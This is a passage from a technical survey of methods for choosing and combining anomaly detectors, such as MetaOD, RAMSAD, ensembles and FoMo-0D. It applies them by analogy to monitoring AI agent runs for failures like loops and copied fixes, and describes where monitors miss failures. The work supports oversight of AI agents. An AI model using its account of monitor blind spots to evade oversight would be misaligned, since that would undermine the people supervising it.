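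Fung and colleagues' image tests partly support this explanation. They used a generative model to blend normal images into synthetic anomalies, then used these to choose among ten candidate detectors. When the real anomalies were other species, this method found the best candidate in 109 of 200 bird tasks and 62 of 102 flower tasks, while guessing would find it in about one in ten. For defects in industrial products, it succeeded in only 2 of 27 tasks. Pasting a piece of an image elsewhere in the same image looks more like a local defect, but this found the best candidate in only 3 of the 27. The real defects overlapped heavily with normal products, so making the synthetic anomalies more like defects was not enough to make selection reliable.

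Neither the sound study nor *TSB-AutoAD* used agent trajectories, so their results apply to agents only by analogy. They suggest that synthetic tests are most promising for an agent with a narrow job, such as processing refunds, when the operator has reviewed a set of good runs and is choosing only the settings or embeddings of one detector. A general coding agent with unreviewed logs and 24 unrelated monitors is closer to the mixed time series in *TSB-AutoAD*. Its operator could still improve the odds of choosing a good monitor by reviewing some normal runs and shortening the list of monitors, and could compare the selection method with random choice whenever there are real failures to test on.

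## Learning which detector to pick from past tasks

Planted failures are guesses at what real ones look like, but operators who have run agents before may have real failures from earlier deployments. Those failures can't directly show which monitor suits a new agent that does different work. Still, a detector that found most of the failures in a refund agent's runs is a reasonable choice for an agent that handles exchanges. A meta-learned selector systematically uses detectors' results on past tasks to choose one for a new task.

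Learning which detector to pick from past tasks requires a table of how well each candidate detector performed on each past task, which requires labels for those tasks. It also requires a description of each task that summarises its unlabeled data in a few numbers, such as the average length of a run. A rule then compares the new, unlabeled task's description with those of the past tasks and uses the table to predict how well each candidate will perform on that task.

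The labels in the table also depend on what counts as a failure. If the hosting company and the benchmark maintainer each build a table from their own past incidents, they can get different detectors for identical logs, whereas using the same public table gives them the same detector.

### Three past deployments and three detectors

Suppose an operator has confirmed failures from three earlier agents and has computed the AP of three detectors on each. The numbers are invented.

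| Past deployment | Steps per run | Tools | Isolation Forest | k nearest neighbours | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 8 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Bookings | 12 | 7 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Bug fixes | 40 | 15 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The new agent handles exchanges. Its runs average 9 steps and it has 6 tools. If we treat those two numbers as coordinates, the agent is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 from refunds, 3.2 from bookings and 32.3 from bug fixes. Three simple rules predict different APs and pick different detectors.

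| Rule | Isolation Forest | k nearest neighbours | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average all past tasks | **0.58** | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Copy the nearest task | 0.50 | **0.70** | 0.65 |
| Average the two nearest tasks | 0.48 | 0.50 | **0.63** |

The average over all tasks favours Isolation Forest only because of bug fixing, which has little in common with exchanges. Copying the choice from the nearest task relies on a single comparison, and if the refund agent had only a handful of confirmed failures, one more incident could reverse the order of the 0.70 and 0.65 scores. The autoencoder did well on both similar tasks, so it is probably the safest choice here.

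If the new agent instead does web research, with 30 steps per run and 2 tools, the nearest past task is bug fixing, at a distance of 16.4. The match is poor because the table has no web research tasks. Copying the detector choice from bug fixing still gives Isolation Forest with a predicted AP of 0.80, and nothing in that prediction shows how poor the match is.

### The first selectors, for tables of numbers

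Zhao, Rossi and Akoglu (2020) introduced MetaOD in *Automating Outlier Detection via Meta-Learning* and describe it as the first systematic method for this problem. They compare choosing a detector for a new dataset to recommending items to a new user who hasn't rated anything. Past datasets correspond to existing users, candidate detectors to items, and each AP in the table to a rating.

MetaOD compresses the table by matrix factorisation. It gives each dataset i a short list of numbers Uᵢ and each candidate j another list Vⱼ of the same length, chosen so that

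Pᵢⱼ ≈ Uᵢ · Vⱼ,

where Pᵢⱼ is the AP of candidate j on dataset i. Suppose the lists have two entries and a new dataset has U = (0.9, 0.2). A candidate with V = (0.7, 0.1) then has a predicted AP of 0.63 + 0.02 = 0.65, and one with V = (0.2, 0.8) has 0.18 + 0.16 = 0.34. Because only the top choice matters, training rewards ranking the best candidates first instead of reproducing every AP accurately.

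A new dataset has no row in the table, so MetaOD estimates its U from a description of the data. Part of the description is ordinary statistics such as variance and skewness. The rest comes from running four fast detectors, including Isolation Forest, and recording features of their output, such as the largest gap between neighbouring scores. These features are meant to show what kind of outliers the data contain. A regression model trained on the past datasets then predicts U from the description.

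The operator doesn't have to train the other candidates on the new data, so selection is very fast. On two collections of datasets, MetaOD's choices significantly outperformed Isolation Forest, Local Outlier Factor and earlier selectors. Zhao and colleagues say this works only if the new task resembles at least some of the past ones. Their example is learning to ice-skate after learning to roller-blade.

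HPOD, from Zhao and Akoglu (2022), in *Hyperparameter Optimization for Unsupervised Outlier Detection*, tunes the settings of one detector. Its core is a regression model f, trained on labeled past datasets, that predicts AP as

f(λ, m, I),

where λ is a setting of the hyperparameters, m is the description of the dataset, and I is a set of internal metrics computed from the detector's scores. Internal metrics were too weak to choose well by themselves, but here the labeled datasets show how much weight each one deserves.

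Computing I means training the detector with that setting, so HPOD can't try every setting. It starts with ten that worked well on the most similar past dataset. It then fits a cheaper model that estimates f from λ alone, giving a prediction μ and an uncertainty σ for each untried setting. The next setting to try is the one with the largest expected improvement,

EI = σ[uΦ(u) + φ(u)], with u = (μ − b)/σ,

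where b is the best prediction from f so far, and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal. Suppose b is 0.35. A setting with μ = 0.36 and σ = 0.01 has an expected improvement of 0.011, and one with μ = 0.33 and σ = 0.10 has 0.031. HPOD tries the second, because its uncertainty leaves more room for a large gain.

On a dataset of fetal heart recordings, HPOD first selected a setting for Local Outlier Factor that compared each point with 23 neighbours and had an average precision (AP) of 0.287. After 30 rounds, it had selected a different distance measure and 73 neighbours, with an AP of 0.357. The best of the 200 standard settings would have given 0.361.

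Zhao and Akoglu tested HPOD on 39 datasets, each time using the other 38 as the past tasks. Settings chosen by HPOD ranked 58% higher on average than the default for Local Outlier Factor and 66% higher than the default for Isolation Forest. These percentages measure rank among the possible settings, and the gains in AP may be much smaller. HPOD also significantly outperformed Isolation Forest with random settings (p = 0.0003), unlike any of the internal metrics in Ma and colleagues' study. The next-best method was an ensemble that averages the scores from many random settings and uses no past tasks. HPOD's advantage over it was not significant for Local Outlier Factor (p = 0.06).

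Both designs assume that the new data contain some anomalies, but an agent operator may have only a reviewed set of good runs. Schubert, Gupta and Wever (2022), in *Meta-Learning for Automated Selection of Anomaly Detectors for Semi-Supervised Datasets*, tested that case on 15 small datasets after removing every anomaly from the training data. They described each dataset by running up to 18 detectors on it and recording, for each detector, the share of the surrounding space it treats as normal and the share of held-out normal points it wrongly flags. For each dataset, a model trained on the other 14 then ranked 50 randomly configured detectors.

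The measure was again regret, this time in the Matthews correlation coefficient, a score of how well alerts agree with labels, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Basis for the choice | Mean regret |
|---|---|
| Formula using volume and false alarms | 0.15 |
| Random choice | 0.20 |
| False alarms alone | 0.20 |
| Learned selector | 0.24 |
| Volume alone | 0.25 |

The learned selector did no better than random choice. The formula that beat it uses no past tasks at all:

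score = 1 − (volume + false alarm rate)/2.

A detector that treats 20% of the space as normal and wrongly flags 10% of normal points scores 0.85, while one that treats 60% as normal and wrongly flags 2% scores 0.69. The score favours a compact normal region, much as the mass-volume curve does, and Schubert and colleagues could estimate the volume only for datasets with eight features or fewer. The learned selector probably failed partly because it had only 14 past datasets to learn from, and an operator with three or four past deployments has even fewer.

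### Selection as classification

*MSAD* (Sylligardos, Paparrizos and colleagues, 2025) treats choosing a detector for time series as a classification problem, with each detector as a class. It finds the most accurate detector for each labeled past series, cuts the series into windows of equal length, and labels every window with that detector. A classifier then learns to predict the label from the window.

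A new series also has several windows, so the classifier's outputs have to be combined. If P_D(i) is the probability it assigns to detector D for window i, the weight of D is the average over the n windows:

P̄_D = (1/n) Σᵢ P_D(i).

The operator can run the detector with the highest average alone, or run the top few and combine their scores, weighted by these averages. Suppose the probabilities for Isolation Forest are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 in three windows, and those for an autoencoder are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The averages are 0.40 and 0.33, so Isolation Forest would get 55% of the weight if the two were combined. A long trajectory could be handled the same way by splitting it into windows of consecutive steps.

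Sylligardos and colleagues tested 16 kinds of classifier as selectors among 12 detectors, using more than 1,980 time series from 16 datasets. They kept all windows of one series on the same side of the split between training and test data, because similar windows on both sides would make the selectors look more accurate than they were. An operator monitoring agents would likewise need to keep all runs of one task on the same side. When all 16 datasets appeared in training, the best selectors were up to 2.3 times as accurate as the best single detector and 1.9 times as accurate as the average of all 12.

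They then held out each dataset in turn. Picking one detector no longer matched the plain average of all 12, and it barely beat the detector that was best on the training datasets. The two best selectors matched the plain average once they combined about five detectors. On one set of electrocardiograms, no selector beat the best detector from training, probably because heart recordings are so alike that one detector suits nearly all of them. On telemetry from an industrial heating system, selectors did beat that detector, but combining more detectors made their results worse.

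A weakness of this design is that the class label records only which detector was best. In the example of three deployments, a classifier would learn that k nearest neighbours was best for refunds, but not that the autoencoder came within 0.05 of it. Choosing the second-best detector and choosing the worst count as equally wrong. Sylligardos and colleagues estimate that a selector could gain up to 0.1 VUS-PR without picking the best detector more often, if it made better choices the rest of the time.

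### Looking up similar past series

RAMSAD, which Panourgias and colleagues published in October 2026, keeps the full table and does not train a selector. It finds the past series most similar to the new one and averages their rows, like the third rule in the example.

To measure similarity, it cuts each series into segments of up to 8,192 points and turns every segment into an embedding with Chronos-2, a model pretrained to forecast time series. For each segment of the new series, it retrieves the nearest stored segments. It then has to work out which whole series is most similar. For each past series T, it computes

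score(T) = d(T)/q(T),

where d(T) is the average distance of the retrieved segments that came from T, and q(T) is the share of the new series' segments that matched at least one of them. Lower is better. Suppose the new series has four segments. One past series matches all four at an average distance of 0.4, so its score is 0.4/1 = 0.4. Another matches only one, but at a distance of 0.2, so its score is 0.2/0.25 = 0.8. The first ranks higher, because one close match can be a coincidence.

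RAMSAD takes the k past series with the lowest scores, six by default, and averages each detector's past performance over them:

V̄_D = (1/k) Σ V(T, D), summed over the k retrieved series,

where V(T, D) is the VUS-PR of detector D on series T. It selects the detector with the highest average. For an ensemble of ten, it takes the ten highest.

The operator can add a new detector without retraining by running it on the past series and adding a column to the table. An optional step adjusts the embeddings so that segments from datasets with similar written descriptions lie closer together. This step uses the descriptions only during training, so a new series doesn't need one.

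### What happens on an unseen domain

Panourgias and colleagues tested RAMSAD on 870 labeled series from nine domains, using the same split as TSB-AutoAD. The table covered 32 detectors and 619 of the series, and the other 251 were the test set. In the first test, every domain appeared in the table. In the second, they removed one domain at a time from the table and tested on series from that domain.

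SATzilla was the strongest earlier selector. It was built to choose among programs that solve logic problems, and it learns to predict each candidate's performance from a description of the task.

| Method | Detectors run on the new series | VUS-PR, known domains | VUS-PR, unseen domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAMSAD, ensemble of ten | 10 | 0.77 | about 0.67 |
| RAMSAD, one detector | 1 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
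| SATzilla | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Ensemble of all detectors | 32 | 0.64 | Unchanged |
| UADB, a new model trained on all detectors' scores | 32 | 0.62 | Unchanged |
| Best selector with no labeled history | – | 0.40 | Unchanged |

The 0.67 follows from the ensemble's reported lead of 17 points over SATzilla. Removing a domain doesn't affect the last three methods, because they don't use the table and the test series stay the same.

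RAMSAD lost about a fifth of its score on unseen domains, and SATzilla lost more than a quarter. Both had labels only from other domains, but they still did better than the best selector with no labeled history.

The loss on unseen domains changes whether picking one detector looks better than running all 32. On known domains, the detector RAMSAD picked beat the full ensemble by 0.10. On unseen domains it trailed by 0.05, although the difference in average rank was not statistically significant. *MSAD* found the same pattern with other selectors and a smaller pool. The ensemble of ten selected detectors did best on both known and unseen domains. On unseen domains it led the ensemble of all 32 by only about 2 points, but it ran 4.7 times faster. Speed matters less for an agent operator because most detectors cost little compared with running the agent, so the case for selecting ten instead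 of running them all is weaker.

Results varied widely across series. With six neighbours and the adjusted embeddings, the standard deviation was 0.32 on known domains and 0.38 on unseen ones, so the result for an operator's one new agent could be far from the average. The 0.59 also mainly reflects four domains, because web services, medicine, industrial facilities and synthetic data supplied 208 of the 251 test series. Finance, environment and traffic together supplied 14.

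It also depends on the embeddings. The next table gives RAMSAD's results with six neighbours and different pretrained models, without the optional adjustment.

| Embedding model | Known domains | Unseen domains |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Toto | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| TimesFM | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Moment | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Flowstate | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Moirai | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Mantis | 0.68 | 0.39 |
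| Tirex | 0.67 | 0.50 |

On known domains the eight models are within 0.08 of one another. On unseen domains they differ by 0.17, and four do worse than SATzilla's 0.50. Toto comes second on known domains but sixth on unseen ones, so an embedding's performance on familiar tasks doesn't reliably predict how it will do on new ones. An operator would need to hold out whole deployments to measure performance on new tasks.

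The size of the table mattered less. With a random tenth of it, about 62 series, RAMSAD still did better on unseen domains than SATzilla did with the whole table. On known domains, RAMSAD needed 80% of the table to beat SATzilla. Panourgias and colleagues conclude that closeness in the embedding space matters more than belonging to the same named domain. They did not test how to recognise a new series that is far from everything in the table, like the web research agent's in the example.

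### Asking a language model to choose

A language model has been trained on many papers about detectors, so it might be able to choose one without a table. *PyOD 2* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2024) added such a selector to PyOD, a widely used open-source library of detectors. The selector works in three steps.

1. A language model reads each detector's paper and code and lists its strengths and weaknesses as short tags, such as "effective in high-dimensional data".
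2. The software computes statistics of the new dataset, such as its number of features, skewness and noise level, and the language model turns them into similar tags.
3. Each detector gets a score for how well its strengths match the dataset's tags, minus a penalty for relevant weaknesses. The language model picks one of the detectors that score above a threshold and explains its choice.

Chen and colleagues tested this with ten deep-learning detectors on 17 public datasets and ranked five approaches by AUROC on each. The selector's average rank was 2.41 (lower is better), compared with 2.65 for always using an autoencoder, 3.41 for always using a detector called LUNAR, and 4.06 for the average performance of all ten detectors. The selector's lead over the autoencoder totals four places across the 17 datasets, which could easily be chance. The language model may also have read published results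 on these datasets, which would make its choices look better than they would be on private data.

The selector accepts written notes from the user, but adding them slightly worsened its average rank, to 2.47. Notes might help more with agents, because the hosting company could write that runaway loops are failures and copied fixes are not, which no log statistic shows. *PyOD 2* did not test notes of that kind.

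Panourgias and colleagues measured how much a table of labeled cases helps a language model choose a detector. They asked Mistral Large 3 (675 billion parameters) to choose among the detectors for each time series. Its choices averaged a VUS-PR of 0.28 to 0.42, depending on whether it received statistics, images or written summaries of the series. When they also gave it the five most similar past series that RAMSAD had retrieved, with every detector's score on them, the average rose to between 0.66 and 0.72.

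Mistral Large 3 is well behind today's strongest models, which might do better unaided. But even with the labeled cases, it scored slightly below the 0.74 that RAMSAD reached by averaging over similar cases. Most of the useful information evidently came from the cases, and the language model's reasoning added little.

### What a bank of agent deployments would need

No one has tried any of these selectors on agent trajectories. RAMSAD works only on series of single numbers, so an operator would have to replace its embeddings with ones that summarise many runs of an agent. The averaging rule would work unchanged, because it needs only a table and a similarity measure.

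Labels take the most work to collect, because each past deployment needs enough confirmed failures to rank the detectors reliably. If one run in a hundred fails, finding 20 failures by reading random runs takes about 2,000 runs per deployment, or 60,000 for 30 deployments. Running 24 monitors on each deployment takes only 720 evaluations. An operator could save effort by reading only the runs that a current monitor flags, but then failures that the monitor missed would count as normal, and the table would favour detectors that resemble that monitor. Planting failures would take even less work, but the selector would then learn which detectors catch planted failures rather than real ones.

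The bank would also need a common log format and a written definition of failure for each deployment, so that operators can leave out rows whose definition of failure differs from their own.

No public bank of this kind appears to exist yet. Naagarajan and Streif's 13 datasets come closest in form, since the same scoring methods were run on all of them. But Schubert and colleagues' selector learned nothing useful from 14 datasets, and some of the 13 contain arithmetic problems instead of tool use. TRAVERSE covers only coding and computer-use tasks. A company that runs dozens of agents and reviews their incidents is probably better placed to build a bank than anyone working from public data.

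Even a company with a bank of past tasks will often face a domain the bank doesn't cover, because a new agent or set of tools can change which detector works. A selector whose bank held only Naagarajan and Streif's airline tasks could recommend transcript length for their retail tasks, which does worse than guessing there. Detectors that count calls to particular tools have a similar problem, because their past performance doesn't show how well they would work with new tools.

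The detector in *OpenClawBench* did nearly as well on a new language model when the kind of task and the labeling scheme stayed the same. A refund agent's new data may therefore still resemble the old refund records after an operator upgrades its model, but may not after the operator gives it a web browser.

Operators can test a selector on their own bank of past deployments before relying on it. They hold out each deployment in turn, let the selector choose a detector using the rest, and compare its choice with the detector that was best on average and with an ensemble of the whole pool. They can also measure how far each held-out deployment was from its nearest neighbour. If the selector beats both alternatives only at short distances, they have a rough distance limit beyond which to use the ensemble instead.

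## Using ensembles or pretrained detectors instead of picking one

An operator whose new agent resembles no past deployment can still run every detector in the pool and combine the scores. In the earlier example, the hosting company needs detector L, which scores runs by length, and the benchmark maintainer needs C, which scores them by how unusual their commands are. An ensemble of L and C gives each operator some chance of catching the failures it cares about. Alternatively, an operator can use a pretrained detector, a single network that its developers have trained on a huge number of artificial datasets and that can be applied to new runs without tuning. Both approaches still rely on assumptions about failures, either in the rule that combines the scores or in the artificial outliers used for training.

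### Combining the scores

Detectors produce scores in different units. Isolation Forest gives a number between 0 and 1, a neighbour-based detector gives a distance, and an autoencoder gives a squared error. If an operator simply added these up, the detector with the largest numbers would dominate. The usual remedy is to turn each score s into a z-score,

z = (s − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that detector's scores over all runs. If distances average 12 with a standard deviation of 4, a distance of 20 becomes 2. An Isolation Forest score of 0.60 also becomes 2 if those scores average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05.

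In *TSB-AutoAD*, Liu and colleagues tested three rules for combining detectors' z-scores. The first takes the mean and the second takes the maximum. The third, the average of maxima, splits the detectors into random groups and averages the highest score from each group.

Suppose an operator has four detectors, and only D uses the number of history commands. Each threshold in the last row would flag 1% of normal runs if the four detectors' scores on those runs were independent and each followed a bell curve. Bold marks an alert.

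| Run | A | B | C | D | Mean | Maximum | Average of maxima (two pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied fix | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.00 | **4.00** | **2.00** |
| Loop that looks slightly odd to every detector | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | **1.50** | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Harmless run with one odd reading | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | **3.00** | 1.50 |
| Threshold | | | | | 1.16 | 2.81 | 1.97 |

The mean misses the copied fix because three detectors score it as normal. The maximum flags the copied fix, but it also flags the harmless run and misses the loop, which the mean catches. The average of maxima narrowly flags the copied fix and does not flag the harmless run.

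Taking the maximum score requires a higher threshold as detectors are added. If each detector alone would flag 1% of normal runs, four independent detectors would together flag 3.9%, and 24 would flag 21%. To keep the combined rate at 1%, the operator has to raise the threshold from 2.33 for one detector to 2.81 for four and 3.34 for 24. The copied fix, which scored 4, would still raise an alert. Under the mean, its combined score would be 4/24, or 0.17, which is within the ordinary variation of normal runs.

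How much averaging helps with the loop depends on how similar the detectors are. If the z-scores of any two detectors have a correlation of ρ on normal runs, the mean of m z-scores has a standard deviation of

√((1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m).

The average score of 24 independent detectors has a standard deviation of 0.20, so a loop that scores 1.5 on all of them is more than 7 standard deviations from normal. If the detectors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5, the standard deviation rises to 0.72 and the same loop is only 2.1 standard deviations from normal. Twenty-four detectors that use the same features therefore separate the loop from normal behaviour much less clearly than 24 independent ones.

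Real runs of Naagarajan and Streif's customer-service agents illustrate the trade-off. With each detector set to a 10% false alarm rate, the activation detector caught 80 of 144 failures and the text detector caught 90. Flagging a run whenever either detector does, a version of the maximum rule, would catch 108, but it would raise the false alarm rate to between 10% and 20%, depending on how many false alarms the two share.

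Converting scores to z-scores doesn't make every detector comparable. A detector that outputs 1 for one run in a thousand and 0 for the rest has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so each 1 becomes a z-score of about 32. A score that large would determine the ensemble's maximum and, in a pool of four detectors, its mean. *RAMSeS* criticises earlier ensembles for often assuming that scores have comparable scales. An operator can limit the problem by replacing scores with ranks, but ranks discard how far a run stands out.

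### Seventy variants on nine kinds of time series

Liu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of these alternatives, testing 20 automated methods in 70 variants. Some methods pick one detector, some combine several, and others use existing detectors' scores to train a new one. The time series came from nine domains, with 762 labeled series for training and 308 for testing.

Three baselines help interpret the results. The first picks a detector at random for each series. The second always uses the detector that is best on average. The third labels part of the data in each domain, finds the detector that does best on that part, and uses it for the rest. Over half of the variants did not beat the random pick, 75% did worse than the detector that was best on average, and only about 10% beat the detector chosen using labels.

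The second baseline is harder to beat than it sounds, because Liu and colleagues used the labels of the test series to identify the best detector, which no operator could do in advance. The third is a realistic option for anyone who can obtain the labels. Liu and colleagues count seven variants that beat it, but their ranking places only six above it. Four of the six are meta-learned selectors working on familiar domains, and the other two are the mean of all detectors and the average of maxima.

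The table shows the best variant of each approach, its rank out of 73, and the number of test series on which it beat each baseline.

| Approach | Rank | Beat a random pick | Beat the best on average | Beat labeling and picking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-learned selector, familiar domains (SATzilla) | 2 | 277 | 218 | 123 |
| Mean of all detectors | 4 | 268 | 213 | 141 |
| New model trained on the pool's scores (UADB) | 9 | 246 | 195 | 125 |
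| Meta-learned selector, unseen domains (MSAD) | 16 | 204 | 162 | 96 |
| Choice by planted anomalies | 21 | 170 | 142 | 73 |
| Pretrained general-purpose models | 29 | 144 | 143 | 50 |
| Internal metric (excess-mass) | 33 | 140 | 136 | 40 |

Labeling and picking ranked 8th, the detector that was best on average ranked 19th, and random choice ranked 28th. The mean of all detectors beat labeling and picking on fewer than half of the series but still ranked higher, probably because it rarely does very badly. That helps an operator who has one new agent and no way to check the choice.

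The ensemble benefited somewhat from labels, though, because Liu and colleagues used the labeled training series to tune every detector in the pool before the comparison. An operator without labels would be averaging detectors with default or arbitrary settings, and would probably get worse results.

The quality of the pool matters. When Liu and colleagues kept only the ten strongest detectors, the ensemble improved substantially, while the best meta-learned selectors got worse because they had fewer specialists to choose from. But identifying the ten strongest requires labels. The six standard detectors that *MAADBench* tested on agent steps were all weak, so averaging their scores is unlikely to help much.

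Combining detectors does not guarantee good results either. SELECT, which builds an ensemble from detectors that agree with a consensus, ranked 62nd, and a method that repeatedly moves towards the most typical score ranked 66th, both far worse than random choice. Unlike the plain mean, these methods discard the detectors that disagree, much as a consensus metric does when it picks a single candidate. HITS, which keeps every detector but gives more weight to trusted ones, ranked 15th.

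The ranking of the methods depended on the type of anomaly. Averaging all the detectors did best on series whose anomalies were single points, while meta-learned selectors did better on series with anomalous stretches. By analogy, an ensemble might be better at catching a single bad tool call than a long drift away from the task, but a step in an agent's trajectory is not much like a point in a sensor reading.

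The split between series with one anomaly and series with several is probably more relevant to agents, because an operator looking for a rare failure is closer to the single-anomaly case. SELECT and several other methods based on agreement did poorly on series with one anomaly and noticeably better on series with several. The plain mean and the meta-learned selectors were among the leaders on both.

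Selectors lost most of their lead on unseen domains. SATzilla fell from 2nd place to 17th and MSAD from 3rd to 16th, while the ensembles kept their scores because they do not learn from past tasks. Even this comparison may overstate how well both selectors and ensembles perform, since the detectors' settings appear to have come from labeled series in all nine domains.

The ensemble's main disadvantage was its running time. It has to run all 23 or 32 detectors on each series, and was orders of magnitude slower than the meta-learned selectors. For agent operators, this matters mainly if a monitor has to score every step before the agent takes the next one.

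### Smaller ensembles and learned combinations

Liu and colleagues propose a compromise called selective ensembling (SENSE). A selector ranks the detectors for the new series, and the operator runs only the top k and combines their scores, for example by taking the mean. The selector can be meta-learned, such as SATzilla, or it can be a test on planted anomalies if no labeled history exists.

When SATzilla ranked the detectors on familiar domains, accuracy stopped improving after the top three were combined. On unseen domains, the ensemble needed 11 to 13 detectors to match the mean of the whole pool. The benefit of combining several was clearest when detectors were ranked using planted anomalies, because the top-ranked detector was often the wrong choice. Operators should therefore keep more detectors in the ensemble when they trust the ranking less.

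SENSE can still discard the one detector needed to catch a copied fix. If the maintainer plants only loops, detectors that measure length will take the top three places and the one that checks history commands will be dropped. The copied fix will then be missed however the remaining scores are combined.

*RAMSeS* instead uses stacking, in which a second model learns which combinations of the detectors' scores indicate an anomaly. This model is a random forest, a collection of decision trees. A genetic algorithm searches for a good set of detectors to feed it. The algorithm starts with random sets, keeps those that work best, mixes their members, makes a few random changes and repeats. A separate branch of the system uses artificially injected anomalies to pick a single detector.

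The comparison between the two branches is the most useful part of the tests. The figures are F1 scores.

| Data | Stacked ensemble | Single detector |
|---|---|---|
| Medical series, one variable | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Environmental series, one variable | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Industrial series, one variable | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Server machines, 38 variables | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Water pumps, 8 variables | 0.78 | 0.55 |

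Stacking did worse than using a single detector on all three groups of single-variable series, but much better on the water pumps, where faults show up in several sensors at once. In one pump failure, the flow dropped from 32 to 3.2 litres a minute while the temperature fell slightly. The ensemble reached an F1 of 0.87 on that recording, compared with 0.52 for the single detector. Agent runs also have many features that change together, which might favour stacking. However, the pump recordings were too short for the single-detector branch to estimate its rewards reliably, so part of the gap may not come from combining detectors.

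These results don't show whether stacking beats a plain mean, because *RAMSeS* doesn't report the plain mean's results separately. The system was also tuned on a random fifth of the series from the same three benchmarks, and *RAMSeS* doesn't test it on sequences of events, such as agent logs.

Another group of methods uses the ensemble to label the data and then trains a new detector on those pseudo-labels. AutoOD-A starts with the points on which most detectors agree. It trains a classifier on them, drops detectors that fit the labels badly, updates the set of trusted labels and repeats until the set stops changing. AutoOD-C instead starts with a large set of noisy labels and removes those that a classifier fits poorly early in training.

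UADB trains a "booster" model to reproduce the scores of an existing detector or ensemble. It then corrects those scores using their differences from the booster's scores, and retrains the booster on the corrected scores. The aim is for the booster to adapt to the structure of the data and fix some of the original detector's mistakes.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, the extra training did not help. UADB started from the mean of all detectors, which ranked 4th by itself, but the best version of UADB ranked 9th. AutoOD-A's classifier ranked 68th, while a simple average of the detectors AutoOD-A had selected as reliable ranked 10th.

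A model trained on pseudo-labels can also learn to miss the same failures as the ensemble. If most detectors give the copied fix an ordinary score, it enters the training set as a normal run, and the new model learns to treat similar runs as normal. Training on pseudo-labels is more promising when the ensemble already finds most failures and the operator wants one faster model that gives similar scores.

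### Training one detector on artificial datasets

A pretrained detector needs no pool of candidate detectors. *FoMo-0D* (Shen, Wen and Akoglu, 2024) introduced the first one for tables of numbers. It was trained on artificial datasets, with each entire dataset serving as one training example.

1. Choose a random recipe φ for generating normal data.
2. Draw normal points from the recipe, and draw outliers from an altered version of it.
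3. Give the network some of the normal points as context D, along with a mixture of other normal points and outliers whose labels are hidden.
4. Have the network estimate the probability q that each hidden label y is correct for its point x, and adjust its weights to reduce −log q(y | x, D).

FoMo-0D's recipes place normal points in up to five clusters with up to 100 features. To make outliers, Shen and colleagues multiply the variance of some features by five and keep only points outside the region holding 90% of the original distribution. Suppose normal runs average 14 steps and 3 edits, with standard deviations of 4 and 1. If the altered recipe spreads out the number of edits, it might produce a run with 14 steps and 6 edits. That run becomes an outlier because it is 3 standard deviations from the centre, beyond the 90% boundary at about 2.1. The recipe would discard a run with 15 steps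 and 4 edits because it falls inside the boundary.

Training on 1.6 million such datasets took about 25 hours on one GPU. An operator then supplies a table of normal data as context, followed by the points to score. The network's weights stay fixed, and there are no hyperparameters to tune. In effect, it approximates

p(y | x, D) ∝ ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(D | φ) p(φ) dφ,

which averages the answers that different recipes would give. Recipes count for more if they explain the context well, p(D | φ), and if the developers used them often in training, p(φ). The second factor is where the developers' assumptions about outliers enter.

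Shen and colleagues compared FoMo-0D with 26 other detectors on the 57 datasets of ADBench. Only DTE-NP, a neighbour-based method, was significantly better than FoMo-0D (p = 0.016). The difference between FoMo-0D and k nearest neighbours, the second-best method, was not significant (p = 0.106). Those comparisons ran the other methods with their developers' recommended settings. When Shen and colleagues averaged DTE-NP's results over several settings, which gives the performance someone choosing a setting blindly should expect, its advantage was no longer significant (p = 0.112).

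FoMo-0D, a pretrained network, takes 7.7 milliseconds to score a point. On the largest dataset, k nearest neighbours took 1.4 seconds to prepare and then 0.17 milliseconds per point, while one deep-learning detector took more than three minutes to train. FoMo-0D therefore saves time mainly compared with deep-learning detectors.

### The choice of outliers replaces the choice of detector

Ding, Wen and colleagues (2026) extended this approach in *From Zero to Hero* with a larger network, OutFormer, and five kinds of artificial outlier. Before building OutFormer, they trained a separate copy of the FoMo-0D network on each kind and tested each copy on all five. The table shows AUROCs for two of the five copies and, for comparison, two ordinary detectors.

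| Outliers in the test | Trained on broken relations | Trained on stretched clusters | k nearest neighbours | Isolation Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken relations: ordinary values in an unusual combination | **0.994** | 0.862 | 0.849 | 0.677 |
| Extreme values in some features | 0.813 | 0.902 | 0.890 | 0.776 |
| A causal link between features removed or reversed | 0.759 | 0.979 | 0.980 | 0.964 |
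| Extra noise in one feature and those that depend on it | 0.765 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.947 |
| Stretched clusters, as in FoMo-0D | 0.748 | **0.941** | 0.864 | 0.742 |

The network trained on broken relations was almost perfect on that type of outlier but scored between 0.748 and 0.813 on the other four types. K nearest neighbours did better on all four without any pretraining. Most of the tests changed the normal data along with the outliers, which could explain part of the drop. But the first two rows use the same kind of normal data, so the fall in AUROC between them, from 0.994 to 0.813, comes from the type of outlier alone.

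For an agent, a broken relation could be a long run with no edits, and an extreme value could be an unusual number of history commands in a run. A pretrained network that excels at detecting broken relations may do no better than a simple detector on extreme values. The operator doesn't have to choose a detector, but the developers' choice of training outliers has much the same effect, and the operator has no labels to check it with.

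The network trained on stretched clusters transferred much better, but on types other than its own, its results were within about 0.013 of those of k nearest neighbours. It may have learned something close to measuring the distance to nearby normal points. That is a sensible general rule, but operators could already use it.

OutFormer trains on all five types. Simply mixing them lowered the original network's average AUROC on ADBench from 0.920 to 0.898, because the other types crowded out the stretched clusters. Ding and colleagues fixed this with a curriculum that adjusts the mixture during training to favour kinds of dataset on which the network is confidently right about some points and confidently wrong about others. This raised the average to 0.926, a small gain over training on stretched clusters alone.

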